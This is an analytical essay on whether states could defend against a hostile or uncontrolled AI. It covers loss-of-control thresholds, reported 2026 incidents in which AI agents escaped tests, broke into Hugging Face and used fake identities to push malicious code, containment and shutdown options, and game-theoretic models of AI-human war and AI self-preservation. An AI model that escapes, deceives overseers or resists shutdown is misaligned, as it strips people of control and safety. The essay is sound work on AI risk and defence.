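# Whether militaries could counter a hostile advanced AI they cannot control

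## What counts as a hostile AI, and who would have to stop it

A hostile AI is an AI system that works against the defender, either on its own initiative or on a rival's orders. Armed forces plan against human opponents such as foreign armies, insurgents and terrorists, and nobody knows whether they could stop a capable hostile AI. The obvious tool for fighting a fast and skilled AI is another AI built the same way, but developers cannot yet guarantee that their own advanced systems will stay within the limits they set. A country that cannot control its own AI systems may therefore be unable to rely on its defences.

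Patrick Sullivan, a US Army lieutenant colonel in the Army War College's class of 2017, argued in the college's online journal, War Room, that national strategy needed hedges against "uncontrolled, hostile AI", at a time when there was little such AI to fight. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, argues that defence planning still deals with states and human groups and overlooks self-directed AI. The question became practical in July 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a terminal) got out of a test at the developer OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

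### When an AI is out of control

Control means the ability to direct an AI system, limit what it does and stop it. An uncontrolled AI is one that its developer can no longer direct, correct or switch off in time to prevent harm. An opinion article, Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* (2026), gives the example of a military logistics system whose operator withdraws its permission to redirect shipments. The screen confirms the order, but a software agent that has taken over part of the job keeps issuing changes through another service, past the point when anyone can safely cancel them. Control of that operation has failed because the operator's order did not take effect in time, whether or not anyone can prove that the machine intended anything.

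Much of the literature uses the term "rogue AI". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good headlines but hinders understanding, and this criticism is probably right. Defining a hostile AI by what people can still do to the system, rather than by its motives, avoids the anthropomorphism.

Experts disagree about how bad things must get before "loss of control" applies, which explains some apparently contradictory statements. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said in November 2026 that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, according to the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026). The same article reports that the United Nations' scientific panel on AI sets the threshold at the point where humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The 2026 International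 AI Safety Report sets a much higher threshold. It requires that systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be "extremely costly or impossible", a definition that Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts. Russell's events happened, but none of them comes near that threshold. A graded scale is more useful here than a yes or no. At the highest level in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, corrective measures no longer work.

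AI agents in late 2026 can find and exploit software flaws, use exposed credentials and pass messages to one another through unauthorised channels. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs the developer Anthropic, wrote that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports his forecast. It also reports that when outages hit Microsoft, US air traffic and a large bank in November, the homeland security secretary passed on a contact's suggestion that superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field) might be to blame, though he said he was 98 per cent certain that the outages were not cyberattacks. The explanations that emerged were a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity. As of late November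 2026, there is no public evidence that any AI system has become impossible for humans to stop.

### Whose AI it is

The debate often treats three different situations as one: a state's own AI that has escaped its control, a rival's AI that has escaped the rival's control, and a rival's AI that the rival is using as a weapon. The defender has very different options in each, and much of the difference depends on model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, so *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) includes protecting weights in its advice to governments.

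A state is in the most favourable position to stop a hostile AI when the AI is its own. If an American company's system stopped responding to the company and began damaging American networks, the company would still have the original weights, so its engineers could study an identical copy and test countermeasures on it. At the start, the company could probably also cut the power, because the system would be running on machines the company owns or rents, and the people who run them are subject to American law. The United States would not need to negotiate with a foreign government until copies turned up on machines abroad. If the system was copying itself, the defender's position would get worse by the hour.

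When a rival country's AI escapes, the rival's developer holds the weights, and the rival's officials can order the data centres on their territory to shut down. The defender can negotiate with the rival's government for the weights, logs and location of machines, but that government cannot provide what the defender most wants, an order that the AI will follow. It may also refuse to share the weights, because they may be the most valuable technology it owns and handing them over means admitting the escape. If it refuses, Gruetzemacher's alternative to coordination is to violate the other country's sovereignty. China has done some of the groundwork for a better outcome. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes how China classes AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and how a national standards committee issued an emergency-response guide for generative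 AI services in September 2025. These are plans for domestic emergencies, which fall short of an agreement to warn Washington about one.

Weaponised AI is a hostile AI that remains under the control of the state or group using it. A rival state holds the weights and could stop the attack, so the defender has someone to threaten or make a deal with. The hardware can be hard to reach, because an attacker can run the system from defended data centres at home or from rented and hijacked machines anywhere, including the defender's own country. If a terrorist group downloaded an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, the defender would have no government to threaten or negotiate with and no way to withdraw the file. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence and head of the White House task force on AI, had this sort of misuse in mind when he warned about models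 released into the "digital atmosphere", as Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* (2026) reports.

Nearly everything a government does in a crisis, apart from defending its systems, depends on who or what is attacking. A well-defended power grid keeps out an intruder whoever gave the orders, and the forum post *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues that if defenders could stop a superintelligence at the moment it tries to do harm, they could also stop escaped systems and malicious users of obedient ones. But the rest of the response can change completely with the attacker. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, in which players faced a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. If China had launched it, players saw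 an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait, but if an AI outside human control was responsible, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. They judged that the United States could hardly do both.

The victim may also be unable to tell whether a rival attacked with an AI or lost control of it, because the model and the servers could be the same in both cases. A rival government would have good reason to claim that a deliberate attack was an escape, and it might prefer to say nothing about a real escape. An attack can also become a loss of control if the attacker releases a system and then cannot recall it.

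How seriously people take the two escape cases depends partly on what they expect AI to become. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes three views of AI, which are that it is overhyped, that it is a powerful but ordinary technology, and that it may develop into an autonomous power. People who hold the second view worry mainly about more actors getting dangerous tools, a concern that fits weaponised AI. An AI that is itself the opponent fits the third view. This division became less clear in 2026, when agents that nobody would call superintelligent escaped from a test.

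### One building or thousands of machines

How much force can achieve depends on where the AI is running. If a model is confined to one data centre, people can cut the building's network link, then its power, and as a last resort destroy it with a missile. Gruetzemacher puts incidents of this size in his lowest class of severity, which a developer can often end without outside help. He thinks an AI that has got beyond one facility has probably spread widely, so authorities are unlikely ever to need to restrict just two or three data centres.

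The problem is copies that nobody has a record of, not large numbers of copies in themselves. Commercial models already run in many data centres at once, and the companies that operate them know which machines to turn off.

Storing a model takes much less hardware than running it. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers in the weights file) takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, which fits on a portable drive. Running it at a useful speed takes a server with several specialised chips that together have enough memory to hold the whole file. An inactive copy of a large model can therefore sit almost anywhere, while an active one needs costly equipment that draws a lot of power and usually has an identifiable owner. Gruetzemacher describes an alternative that splits the weights across many consumer devices, though he concedes that such a system would run with very long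 delays.

Active copies should therefore be easier to find, if anyone were able to look. The Future Society, an advocacy group that works on AI emergencies, says no US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them.

Gruetzemacher calls the best moment to act the "self-exfiltration window", when a capable system has escaped but still depends on machines that people can identify. At the other extreme, he describes a swarm of fairly unsophisticated agents that is hard to eradicate because they keep copying themselves across cloud servers and home devices. These cases suggest that spread can matter as much as intelligence. Bombing one server out of ten thousand would leave the other copies running, and many of those may be in neutral or allied countries. Defenders would then have to attack what all the copies need, such as networks and electricity, which their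 own population needs too. Gruetzemacher estimates that the largest emergency shutdowns would probably affect billions of people through the loss of medical care, food and water.

### The defender's five tasks

Gruetzemacher's sequence of detection, verification, containment, neutralisation and recovery follows the standard US guide to handling computer security incidents. With a hostile AI, attribution (establishing who or what carried out the attack) needs to be a separate step near the start, because of the problem the RAND players ran into. The defender then has five tasks: detect, attribute, contain, disable and recover.

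Detection falls first to whoever runs the affected machines. That may be the developer, if it notices odd activity on its own servers, or a victim that does not know an AI is involved. Intelligence agencies and AI engineers then need to work together to establish who is responsible, since the traces may point to a particular model without showing who is directing it.

Containing the AI means stopping it from spreading and acting, by isolating machines and cutting connections. Disabling it means making sure that no working copy can start again. Gruetzemacher explains why the two should be treated as separate jobs. If the authorities reconnect the networks while a copy survives, they will have to start over against a system that may have learned from the failed attempt. Recovery also has to begin before anyone is certain that the last copy is gone, because hospitals and water companies cannot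 wait that long.

No single organisation can do all of this.

| Who | What it can do | Where its reach ends |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Halt its own systems, cancel access keys, study the weights | Copies on other people's machines |
| Cloud company | Suspend customers and switch off servers | Hardware outside its data centres |
| Civilian cyber agency | Warn network owners and coordinate repairs | Networks whose owners will not or cannot act |
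| Military cyber command | Defend military networks, break into and disable systems abroad | Copies that nobody has located |
| Conventional forces | Destroy a known data centre or its power supply | Copies scattered over many sites or friendly countries |
| Nuclear forces | Damage electronics over a very wide area | Any precision: the damage takes in civilian systems |

The last row refers to a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion above the atmosphere that can damage electronics and power grids. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines it as one of a few extreme measures against an AI that has spread around the world.

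The organisations with the most firepower are at the bottom of the table, and they depend on those at the top for nearly all the information they would need. Sullivan expected this in his War Room essay, arguing that advanced AI would come from private firms whose interests differ from the state's. The RAND players, working from the government's side, also noted that AI talent is concentrated in private companies and that officials would have to ask the owners of affected networks what the AI was doing there. They rated the government's ability to shut down compromised robots, vehicles and industrial controls as poor.

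In the United States, the terms of this partnership are still being negotiated. Clayton's task force, which President Trump set up on 4 October 2026 with 120 days to make recommendations, is working out how companies should report incidents and how industry and government should respond. Clayton has said of AI systems that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible" (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026). That responsibility gives developers a strong reason to keep control of their systems, but it doesn't help them reach a copy on a server they don't own and can't find. By then, the most useful thing a developer can offer is its knowledge of the model.

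## The argument that failing to control an AI means failing to defend against one

A developer knows more about its own model than anyone else does, and it owns or rents the machines the model runs on. If it still can't keep the model within limits, it seems unlikely to do better against a hostile system that somebody else built. It also couldn't rely on a powerful defensive AI to detect, block or disable the hostile one. These are two separate arguments, and either could be right even if the other is wrong.

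### Where the argument comes from

Nobody seems to have published the whole argument in one place, but parts of it date back to at least 2022. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) considered a world with both good and bad AGIs (artificial general intelligences, which could do most mental work at least as well as people). He concluded that the good ones would often fail to protect anyone from the bad ones. He reasoned that people would not trust the good systems, that attack may be easier than defence, and that the defenders would be short of resources.

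Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, came closest to the full argument. They were answering people who want the United States to build superintelligence before China does. These people assume the first state to have it would gain a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. Katzke and Futerman accepted this for the sake of argument, and reasoned that a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the existence of the state that built it, if that state lost control of it.

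Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of the AI safety company Conjecture, made the argument more bluntly to Canadian MPs on 1 December 2025. He also helped found ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies legislators about the risk of extinction from AI. When an MP asked whether Canada would suffer if it stopped and other countries carried on, Alfour replied that no country could control superintelligence and that "any country that develops a superintelligence system will find its national security threatened", according to the *Evidence* (2025) of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics.

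All of them reason from how powerful the system would be, and none compares what a developer can do to its own system with what it could do to somebody else's, perhaps because the answer looks like common sense. A developer has its own system's weights, hardware and logs, but would have none of these for a foreign system. So if it cannot control its own system, it should do worse against a foreign one.

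The tools inference is that a very capable AI works too fast and too skilfully for people to beat it without a comparable AI. A developer that can't control its own AI can't rely on the comparable one either, so the best weapon available is unsafe to use. The defender will probably lose if the access inference is right, and may end up with two hostile systems instead of one if the tools inference is right.

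### Control and defence are different jobs

The access inference is unsound because control and defence are different jobs, not the same job done under better and worse conditions. A developer that only wanted to be safe from its model could delete the file. Control is hard because the developer wants the model to keep working. The model has to write software, run experiments and use a network, and every permission it needs for that work also gives it a way to do damage. Defenders want no work from a hostile AI, so they can block the machines it is attacking from and wipe any they have lost, without worrying about destroying something valuable.

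A bank can't be certain that none of its staff will steal, since they need access to accounts to do their jobs, but it may still be able to keep burglars out of the vault. An AI under development is in a similar position to the staff. It runs on its developer's machines, may hold passwords for internal systems, and may have written some of the developer's code. A foreign AI attacking a defence ministry starts outside the ministry's systems and has to gain similar access first.

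In a 2026 incident, an outsider defended against an AI agent that its operators had failed to control. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran agents through a cyber evaluation, and in 10 of 122 runs they took unapproved actions on the live internet. One tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to win approval for it. According to Eurasia Review, a human maintainer of the project refused the code. The maintainer had no access to the agent's weights or logs and no way to shut it down. Access did help the institute, which noticed unusual data transfers, ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. But a strict version of the access inference rules out a defence like the maintainer's. This is one case, and the agents were far weaker than the systems Alfour and Katzke and Futerman have in mind.

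How much a failure of control should worry a defender depends on what caused it. The institute had deliberately given its agents internet access, and somebody had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. The security expert Bruce Schneier notes in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, on his site Schneier on Security, that OpenAI was also running its models without safety filters in the test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. Failures under those conditions reveal little about what a careful defender could do. A failure would be much more alarming if the developer had the filters on, the network cut and its best people watching, and the system still got out through a flaw nobody knew about. Defence ministries run much of the same commercial software and would have less warning.

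Defence is also harder than control in some ways. A developer decides when to run its model and can stop at any point. An attacker chooses the time and the place, so it can look for the water company with the worst security and wait for a public holiday. If 1,000 organisations each have an independent 99.9 per cent chance of keeping an attacker out, the chance that all of them succeed is only about 37 per cent. Losing one water company wouldn't lose a war, but a single break-in can provide passwords that give the attacker an insider's access to the next target.

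Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a superintelligent system could easily spread copies of itself through the internet, as computer viruses do. Hidden copies would take away much of the defender's great advantage, which is that it only has to destroy the system. The defender may also first encounter the system during the attack, whereas a developer can repeat a test until it understands what went wrong.

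Katzke and Futerman's reasoning does not depend on who has access to the AI, because a system that could beat a superpower would be dangerous whoever held the weights. But it has a different weakness. The decisive advantage that advocates of racing hope for would belong to a state that has factories, satellites, soldiers and a treasury as well as the AI. An escaped AI would begin with whatever it could steal or trick people into giving it, though that might be a lot. Rendall and colleagues repeat a suggestion that such a system could send its source code to foreign governments with little to lose and offer to help them dominate the world. Still, the argument has to show separately that an escaped AI could gain enough resources, because an AI that would make a state's army unbeatable would not necessarily be able to beat that army itself.

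Katzke and Futerman also say that AI would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities jumped very quickly, since otherwise other states would keep pace. The speed of improvement also matters for defence. If AI improves gradually, defenders will have practised on weaker hostile systems, including those that developers failed to control, before they meet strong ones. After a sudden leap, they won't have practised on anything similar.

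Failure to control an AI is therefore some evidence that a defence against it would fail too, but generally weak evidence. It is strong only when the AI overcame the developer's best efforts and could do the same from outside the developer's systems.

### Fighting AI with AI

The idea that a country will need AI to defend itself against AI is close to conventional wisdom. According to openparliament.ca, a questioner in the same Canadian hearings asked whether models could defend the country against the models of rogue states. The blog Planned Obsolescence compares this to the police needing cars to catch criminals who have cars. AI systems can now find so many flaws in important software that developers have to use AI to find and repair them in time. If fraud by AI becomes faster and more subtle, auditors may need AI to spot it. The blog predicts that every country's military will eventually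 depend wholly on AI, and calls this extremely precarious.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's systems, has suggested that the "good guys" could counter misuse of AI with more powerful defensive AI. AISafety.info's *Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?* gives the standard reply. The plan has some promise, but it requires reliably aligning the defensive AI (making it pursue the goals its makers intend), which nobody currently knows how to do. The defensive AI must also keep a strong lead over every unaligned one. That could be difficult if attacking is easier than defending, just as infecting people may be easier than curing them, or if making a system safe also makes it less capable.

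The reply is correct about LeCun's plan as stated. "More powerful defensive AIs controlled by the good guys" assumes the control that is in doubt. This assumption is easy to miss in a misuse case, where the bad AI obeys bad people and it's natural to picture the good AI obeying good people. But if the worry is that AI systems don't reliably obey anyone, it makes little sense to respond by adding a stronger one.

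Testing the defensive AI beforehand would not fully solve this. Rendall and colleagues point out that the most advanced models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour in response. A defence ministry could therefore see a system pass every trial and still not know what it would do in a war. They also cite extensive evidence that clever adversaries can manipulate such models, so a hostile AI might turn the defensive one against its owners without having to defeat it. And they warn that an aligned AI may not stay aligned if it has to compete with powerful misaligned systems. This might happen because a rule that makes the defensive AI wait, or keeps it off other people's computers, is a handicap against an opponent with no such rule, and commanders who are losing would be tempted to remove it.

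Human approval causes a similar difficulty. If officers must approve each action, the defensive AI can move only as fast as they do, but if they stop approving each action to keep up, they give up much of their control. One of the few measures Byrnes thought might work was a friendly AGI that people could not correct, which would remove the delay of waiting for approval. A government that built one would depend entirely on having got the system's goals right at the start.

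Persuasion's *Time for a global moratorium on superintelligence* argues that superintelligent systems would be agents pursuing their own objectives, not tools under human control. If that is right, nobody could use a superintelligence for defence or attack. A rival state's superintelligent weapon, which is the usual reason for wanting one of your own, could not exist. People who fear that weapon are assuming that somebody will have worked out how to control a superintelligence.

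Schneier accepts most of the pessimism but reaches the opposite conclusion. He compares current models to genies, which grant wishes in ways the wisher did not expect or want, and he doesn't think better instructions can ever fully prevent this. He also calls "attempts at control" futile, though he mostly means restrictions on who can have the models, such as export controls and access limits. These don't affect models that people run on their own machines. He proposes giving defenders the best AI available. When agents attacked Hugging Face, it could not use American frontier models to analyse the attack because their developers limit what the models will do in cybersecurity, so it used GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

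Whether a defensive AI is trustworthy enough depends on what it is used for. Hugging Face, for example, needed help with analysis. A model that reads logs and suggests which servers to check can be wrong one time in twenty and still be useful, because an engineer reviews its suggestions before anyone acts. A model with authority to disconnect a power grid in half a second has to be far more dependable. The tools inference is therefore strong when the defensive AI must have wide authority and little supervision, and fairly weak when people can check its work before it matters. Researchers can measure how dependable cyber-capable models are in either role.

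The weakest assumption in the tools inference is that the defensive AI has to be comparable to the hostile one. LeCun himself has argued that something very simple but specialised can kill something much smarter, as a virus can kill a person. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI, the United States needs to build a robust digital immune system* (2025) proposes narrow defensive models of roughly this kind. One would learn what normal readings from a power grid look like and raise the alarm if code started running silently at a substation or voltages were abnormal. Another would sit inside the machines that make DNA to order, compare each requested sequence with a database of pathogen fragments, and halt production if it found toxin genes. Neither model needs to plan, write software or browse the internet, so neither has much opportunity to act against its owner.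 Both can miss an attack or raise a false alarm, but operators already know how to cope with these errors.

Guarding can take much less intelligence than attacking. The UK institute's first sign of trouble was an unusual flow of data, which a simple monitor can notice however clever the sender is. But a narrow model protects only the place where it is installed, and only against activity that looks abnormal, which a skilled attacker would try to avoid. A narrow model also can't go after copies on other people's servers. That would take specialised AI systems built to hunt a hostile one, and the more initiative those systems have, the more the tools inference applies to them.

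A hostile AI may have a control problem too. A misaligned system that wanted to build a more capable successor would have to secretly make sure the successor shared its goals. *Non technical strategies for confronting a human level AI* suggests that such a system might decide the risk was too great and try to flee instead. If so, the difficulty of control would slow the attacker as well. It would offer little protection against a terrorist group using an AI, since the group may not care if the system does more damage than it ordered.

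Control still matters for defence. In a comment on the forum post *We have no plan for preventing loss of control in open models*, a researcher who works on limiting the risk from misaligned models argued that the world is better off if some developers have controlled or aligned their models, preferably the more powerful ones, because those models can then defend against other developers' uncontrolled models. On this view, the argument that failing to control an AI means failing to defend against one is a reason to get control first, and a defender would need control most for tasks that narrow tools can't do.

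### Why systems trained alike may fail alike

After one AI turns hostile, a defender has to decide whether to switch on another, which may have the same fault. Developers train models by rewarding behaviour that stands in for what they want, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour during training. If a common training method tends to instil a bad goal that shows up only in unfamiliar situations, every system trained that way may have it, so a backup AI with the same training wouldn't help much.

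The blog Planned Obsolescence applies this to armed forces. The US and Chinese militaries' AI systems will probably come from broadly similar training, so both might be severely misaligned. They might then cooperate to disempower both governments, even if they had different goals. The blog also considers a future in which one company is so far ahead that no other AI is any use against its systems: "We might be forced to rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude." (Claude is Anthropic's model.) How often similarly trained systems fail together is an open empirical question, and the rate could vary greatly by type of failure.

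Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 70 per cent chance that a developer's training methods are sound. Each system has a 2 per cent chance of turning hostile of its own accord if the methods are sound, and a 40 per cent chance if they aren't. Assume also that once we know whether the methods are sound, seeing how one system behaves doesn't help us predict how another will.

Before anything has gone wrong, the probability that a given system will behave is

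0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.866,

or about 87 per cent. Now one system turns hostile. This could have happened with sound methods (0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014) or with unsound ones (0.3 × 0.40 = 0.12). The unsound route accounts for most of the total of 0.134, so the probability that the methods are sound drops from 0.7 to 0.014 ÷ 0.134, which is about 0.10. For another system built the same way, the probability of good behaviour is now

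0.104 × 0.98 + 0.896 × 0.60 ≈ 0.64.

The developer has not changed this other system. Confidence in it has fallen from 87 to 64 per cent only because the hostile system is evidence about the methods used to make both. If the hostile system was made with unrelated methods, confidence stays at 87 per cent.

| What the defender has learned | Probability that its own system will behave |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 87% |
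| One system built the same way has turned hostile | 64% |
| Two systems built the same way have turned hostile | 60% |
| A system has turned hostile, with an even chance that it was built the same way | 75% |
| A system from unrelated methods has turned hostile | 87% |

The numbers in the table are made up, and its pattern depends on them. Here the first failure causes most of the fall in the defender's confidence in the next system. The second changes little because the defender is already nearly sure its methods are unsound, and even unsound methods produce a well-behaved system 60 per cent of the time. The second failure would matter more to a defender that began 99 per cent sure its methods were sound, since it would still be about 83 per cent sure after one failure but only about 20 per cent sure after two. The size of the fall also depends on the gap between the rates at which sound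 and unsound methods produce hostile systems, here 2 per cent and 40 per cent. If the rates were equal, one failure would not change the chance of another.

In the example, a backup is also less useful if it shares methods with the main system. The chance that both turn hostile is then about 4.8 per cent, more than two and a half times the figure for unrelated methods, which is about 1.8 per cent (0.134 × 0.134). A defender that wants an effective backup should therefore look for a different developer, different training and preferably a different kind of system. This is another reason to favour the narrow grid monitor.

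A figure of 64 per cent might be good enough for a system that only suggests repairs, but relying on it would be reckless for a system that could shut down a country's hospitals. A government certain to lose without such a system might use it anyway.

### How the conclusion depends on whose AI it is

When a state's own AI has escaped, the access inference hardly applies in its original form, since the developer still has the weights and the logs. The failure to control the system still matters, however. If the system got past the developer's best efforts and is now running on machines nobody can identify, the developer has already failed at an easier task and now has less to work with. If it escaped through carelessness and still depends on the company's own servers, the developer can stop trying to get work from it and turn it off, which is much easier than what it failed to do before. The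 tools inference is strongest here, because the most capable defensive AI available is probably a close relative of the escaped system, which makes the 64 per cent figure the relevant one. An older model with a long record or a system from another developer would be safer, if it was strong enough.

If a rival's AI escapes, the access inference applies in full if the rival refuses to share what it knows and the system is at least as capable as those the defender already struggles to control. The inference is weaker if the rival hands over the weights, or if the defender can keep the system out of its networks without shutting down anything essential. The strength of the tools inference depends on how similar the two countries' training methods are. Published research and openly available models spread methods across borders, so the defender may not know how similar they are, and something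 like the 75 per cent row in the table is a reasonable guide. A government that tells its rival how it trained an escaped system would be giving the rival useful information about the rival's own systems.

A rival's weaponised AI is a different case because it hasn't escaped from anyone. The defender's troubles with its own AI are little evidence of whether it can keep this one out. That depends on ordinary matters such as how well the defender has secured its networks, and on the money, spies and hardware the attacking state adds. The access inference holds here mainly where the attacker can get an insider's position, for example through a supplier whose software the defender uses. The tools inference is also somewhat weaker. The AI is hostile because people ordered it to be, so the attack is no evidence that its training was bad. If the rival used the same methods as the defender and its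 weapon is obeying orders, that is mild evidence that the methods work, and in the invented example confidence in the defender's own system rises from 87 to 90 per cent. The defender should be careful with this evidence, since an attacker can tolerate a weapon that sometimes makes mistakes when another country suffers the harm. The rival will also be trying to corrupt the defender's AI, which a calculation about accidental failures leaves out.

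## Whether a hostile AI could be deterred or bargained with

A defender that isn't sure of beating a hostile AI might still keep it from attacking. Deterrence by punishment threatens an attacker with retaliation, while deterrence by denial makes the attack unlikely to succeed. Bargaining offers the attacker something in return for holding back. Governments developed these methods to deal with other governments, and it is unclear how well any of them would work on an AI that nobody directs.

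### What deterrence needs

Punishment deters only an opponent that notices the threat, has something to lose, weighs the costs, and believes the defender will spare it if it holds back. Generous and colleagues doubt that punishment would deter an uncontrolled AI. They argue that economic sanctions, legal liability and even force might lose their effect once the AI could copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computing power or energy. They hedge most of these claims, but state without qualification that such an AI "cannot be coerced by the promise of retaliation". Their argument is one paragraph long, has no model or experiment to support it, and seems stronger for some of the four conditions than for others.

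An AI able to threaten a state would probably know that the state could hit back. Generous and colleagues worry that developers train models on public discussions of how to counter them. A model that has learned the defender's plans this way has also learned what the defender might do to it. Getting a specific warning to an escaped system in time would be harder. The system may act much faster than officials can draft the warning, and it may take the message for a trick or part of a test. A swarm of simple agents, like a computer worm, might not respond to warnings at all.

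Sanctions and lawsuits would achieve little, because an AI owns nothing under present law and has no legal duties. Threats of force might work better. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off, which gives an AI reason to protect its hardware and power supply. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence. It is one of the main reasons to expect an AI to resist shutdown, and also a reason to think that a threat of shutdown would matter to it. Generous and colleagues describe their uncontrolled AI as "self-preserving", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it has nothing to fear. But an AI that needs to succeed only once could ignore the threat. For example, if its goal is to steal a file tonight, being switched off tomorrow would not prevent it from achieving that goal.

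An AI capable of serious harm could probably also weigh the consequences of its actions. To attack a well-defended country, it would have to predict what the defenders would do, and a system that can do this can also work out that an attack might not be worth it. It might attack anyway, since training can leave a system with habits that persist after they stop serving its goals.

The hardest condition to meet is that the AI believes the defender will spare it. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), an article by a law professor and a philosopher, explains why it might not. A company whose AI shares 40 per cent of its goals would rather have one that shares 80 per cent, so it has good reason to delete or retrain the first. The law lets it do so, and the police and armed forces would back the company if the AI resisted. An AI that expects to be shut down however it behaves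 loses nothing more by attacking. This is a better objection to deterrence than the one from Los Alamos, because it applies even to a perfectly rational AI with a great deal to lose.

### Threatening something that can copy itself

If thousands of copies of an AI share one goal, destroying any one of them would barely threaten that goal. Salib and Goldstein suggest treating copies as a single decision-maker if they have identical goals and can coordinate. Such a decision-maker would be unlikely to give way to save one server. Threats would work better if each copy cared mainly about its own survival. Nobody knows which of these a real system would resemble. The defender could threaten the power supply that all the copies share, but the AI might reasonably doubt that the defender would cut off its own people too.

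Wars between states often have limits because each side can hurt something the other wants to protect. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) points out that an AI may have no civilians or cities to protect, and that its data centres may stand in the middle of human cities. Goldstein revives the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 idea of publishing a list of what each attack would lead to. In his version, the list would match each human city with a computing cluster that the AI would lose if it attacked the city. He also suggests giving AI systems their own territory, possibly in Antarctica, to create a border that both sides could respect. These ideas address a real gap, since a threat needs a target that the AI values and can't easily replace. However, an AI that had already spread across thousands of machines would have little reason to accept such a territory.

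Copying weakens denial much less than it weakens punishment. If a dam's controls aren't connected to the internet, 10,000 copies of the AI can't reach them online any more than one can. Denial doesn't depend on finding the copies or on the AI trusting human promises. More copies can make more attempts, though, and even a very small chance of getting in adds up over thousands of attempts. Unlike punishment, denial is also still useful if the AI misjudges its chances and attacks anyway, because the defences remain in place.

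### Why an AI might settle

War destroys things that both sides want, so even enemies have a reason to make a deal. Goldstein applies a standard model of this to AI with roughly human abilities. Two sides compete for resources worth 1 in total. War destroys a fraction *d* of them and the winner takes the rest. If the AI's chance of winning is *p*, then war is worth, on average,

*p*(1 − *d*) to the AI and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to humans.

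If war would destroy a share *d* of the resources, what the two sides can expect from war adds up to 1 − *d*, so by avoiding war they have an extra *d* to share. Suppose the AI has a 30 per cent chance of winning and war would destroy 20 per cent of the resources. War would then give the AI 24 per cent of the resources on average and humans 56 per cent, so any deal that gives the AI between 24 and 44 per cent is better for both than war.

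The best reason to doubt that an uncontrolled AI would be beyond all influence is that an AI that might lose should prefer a good enough offer to a fight, whatever its goals are. The terms could be appalling, though. Few governments would hand over a quarter of everything to a piece of software, although in the model they would be better off doing so than fighting.

The deal also becomes impossible if both sides are too confident. Suppose the AI puts its chance of winning at 60 per cent and humans put theirs at 90 per cent. The AI will want at least 0.48 of the total and humans at least 0.72, which adds up to 1.2, more than there is to share. Goldstein expects such disagreement to be unusually common between humans and AI. There has never been such a war to learn from, scores on AI tests can't be converted into odds of victory, and both sides have reason to bluff. Many people may not believe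 an AI can be an opponent at all, and would put their own chance of winning at 100 per cent.

### The prisoner's dilemma and a way out through trade

In an article first circulated in 2024, Salib and Goldstein say they think humans and AIs would be stuck in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking even though both would be better off at peace. They count shutting an AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it as attacks by humans. The payoffs in their model are illustrative.

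| | Humans attack | Humans hold back |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI holds back** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving them alone. So the AI attacks in either case, and humans do too because they face the same choice. Both end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. This result assumes that striking first gives an advantage. Where defence is strong, an attack is worth less and the dilemma may disappear, which is another argument for denial.

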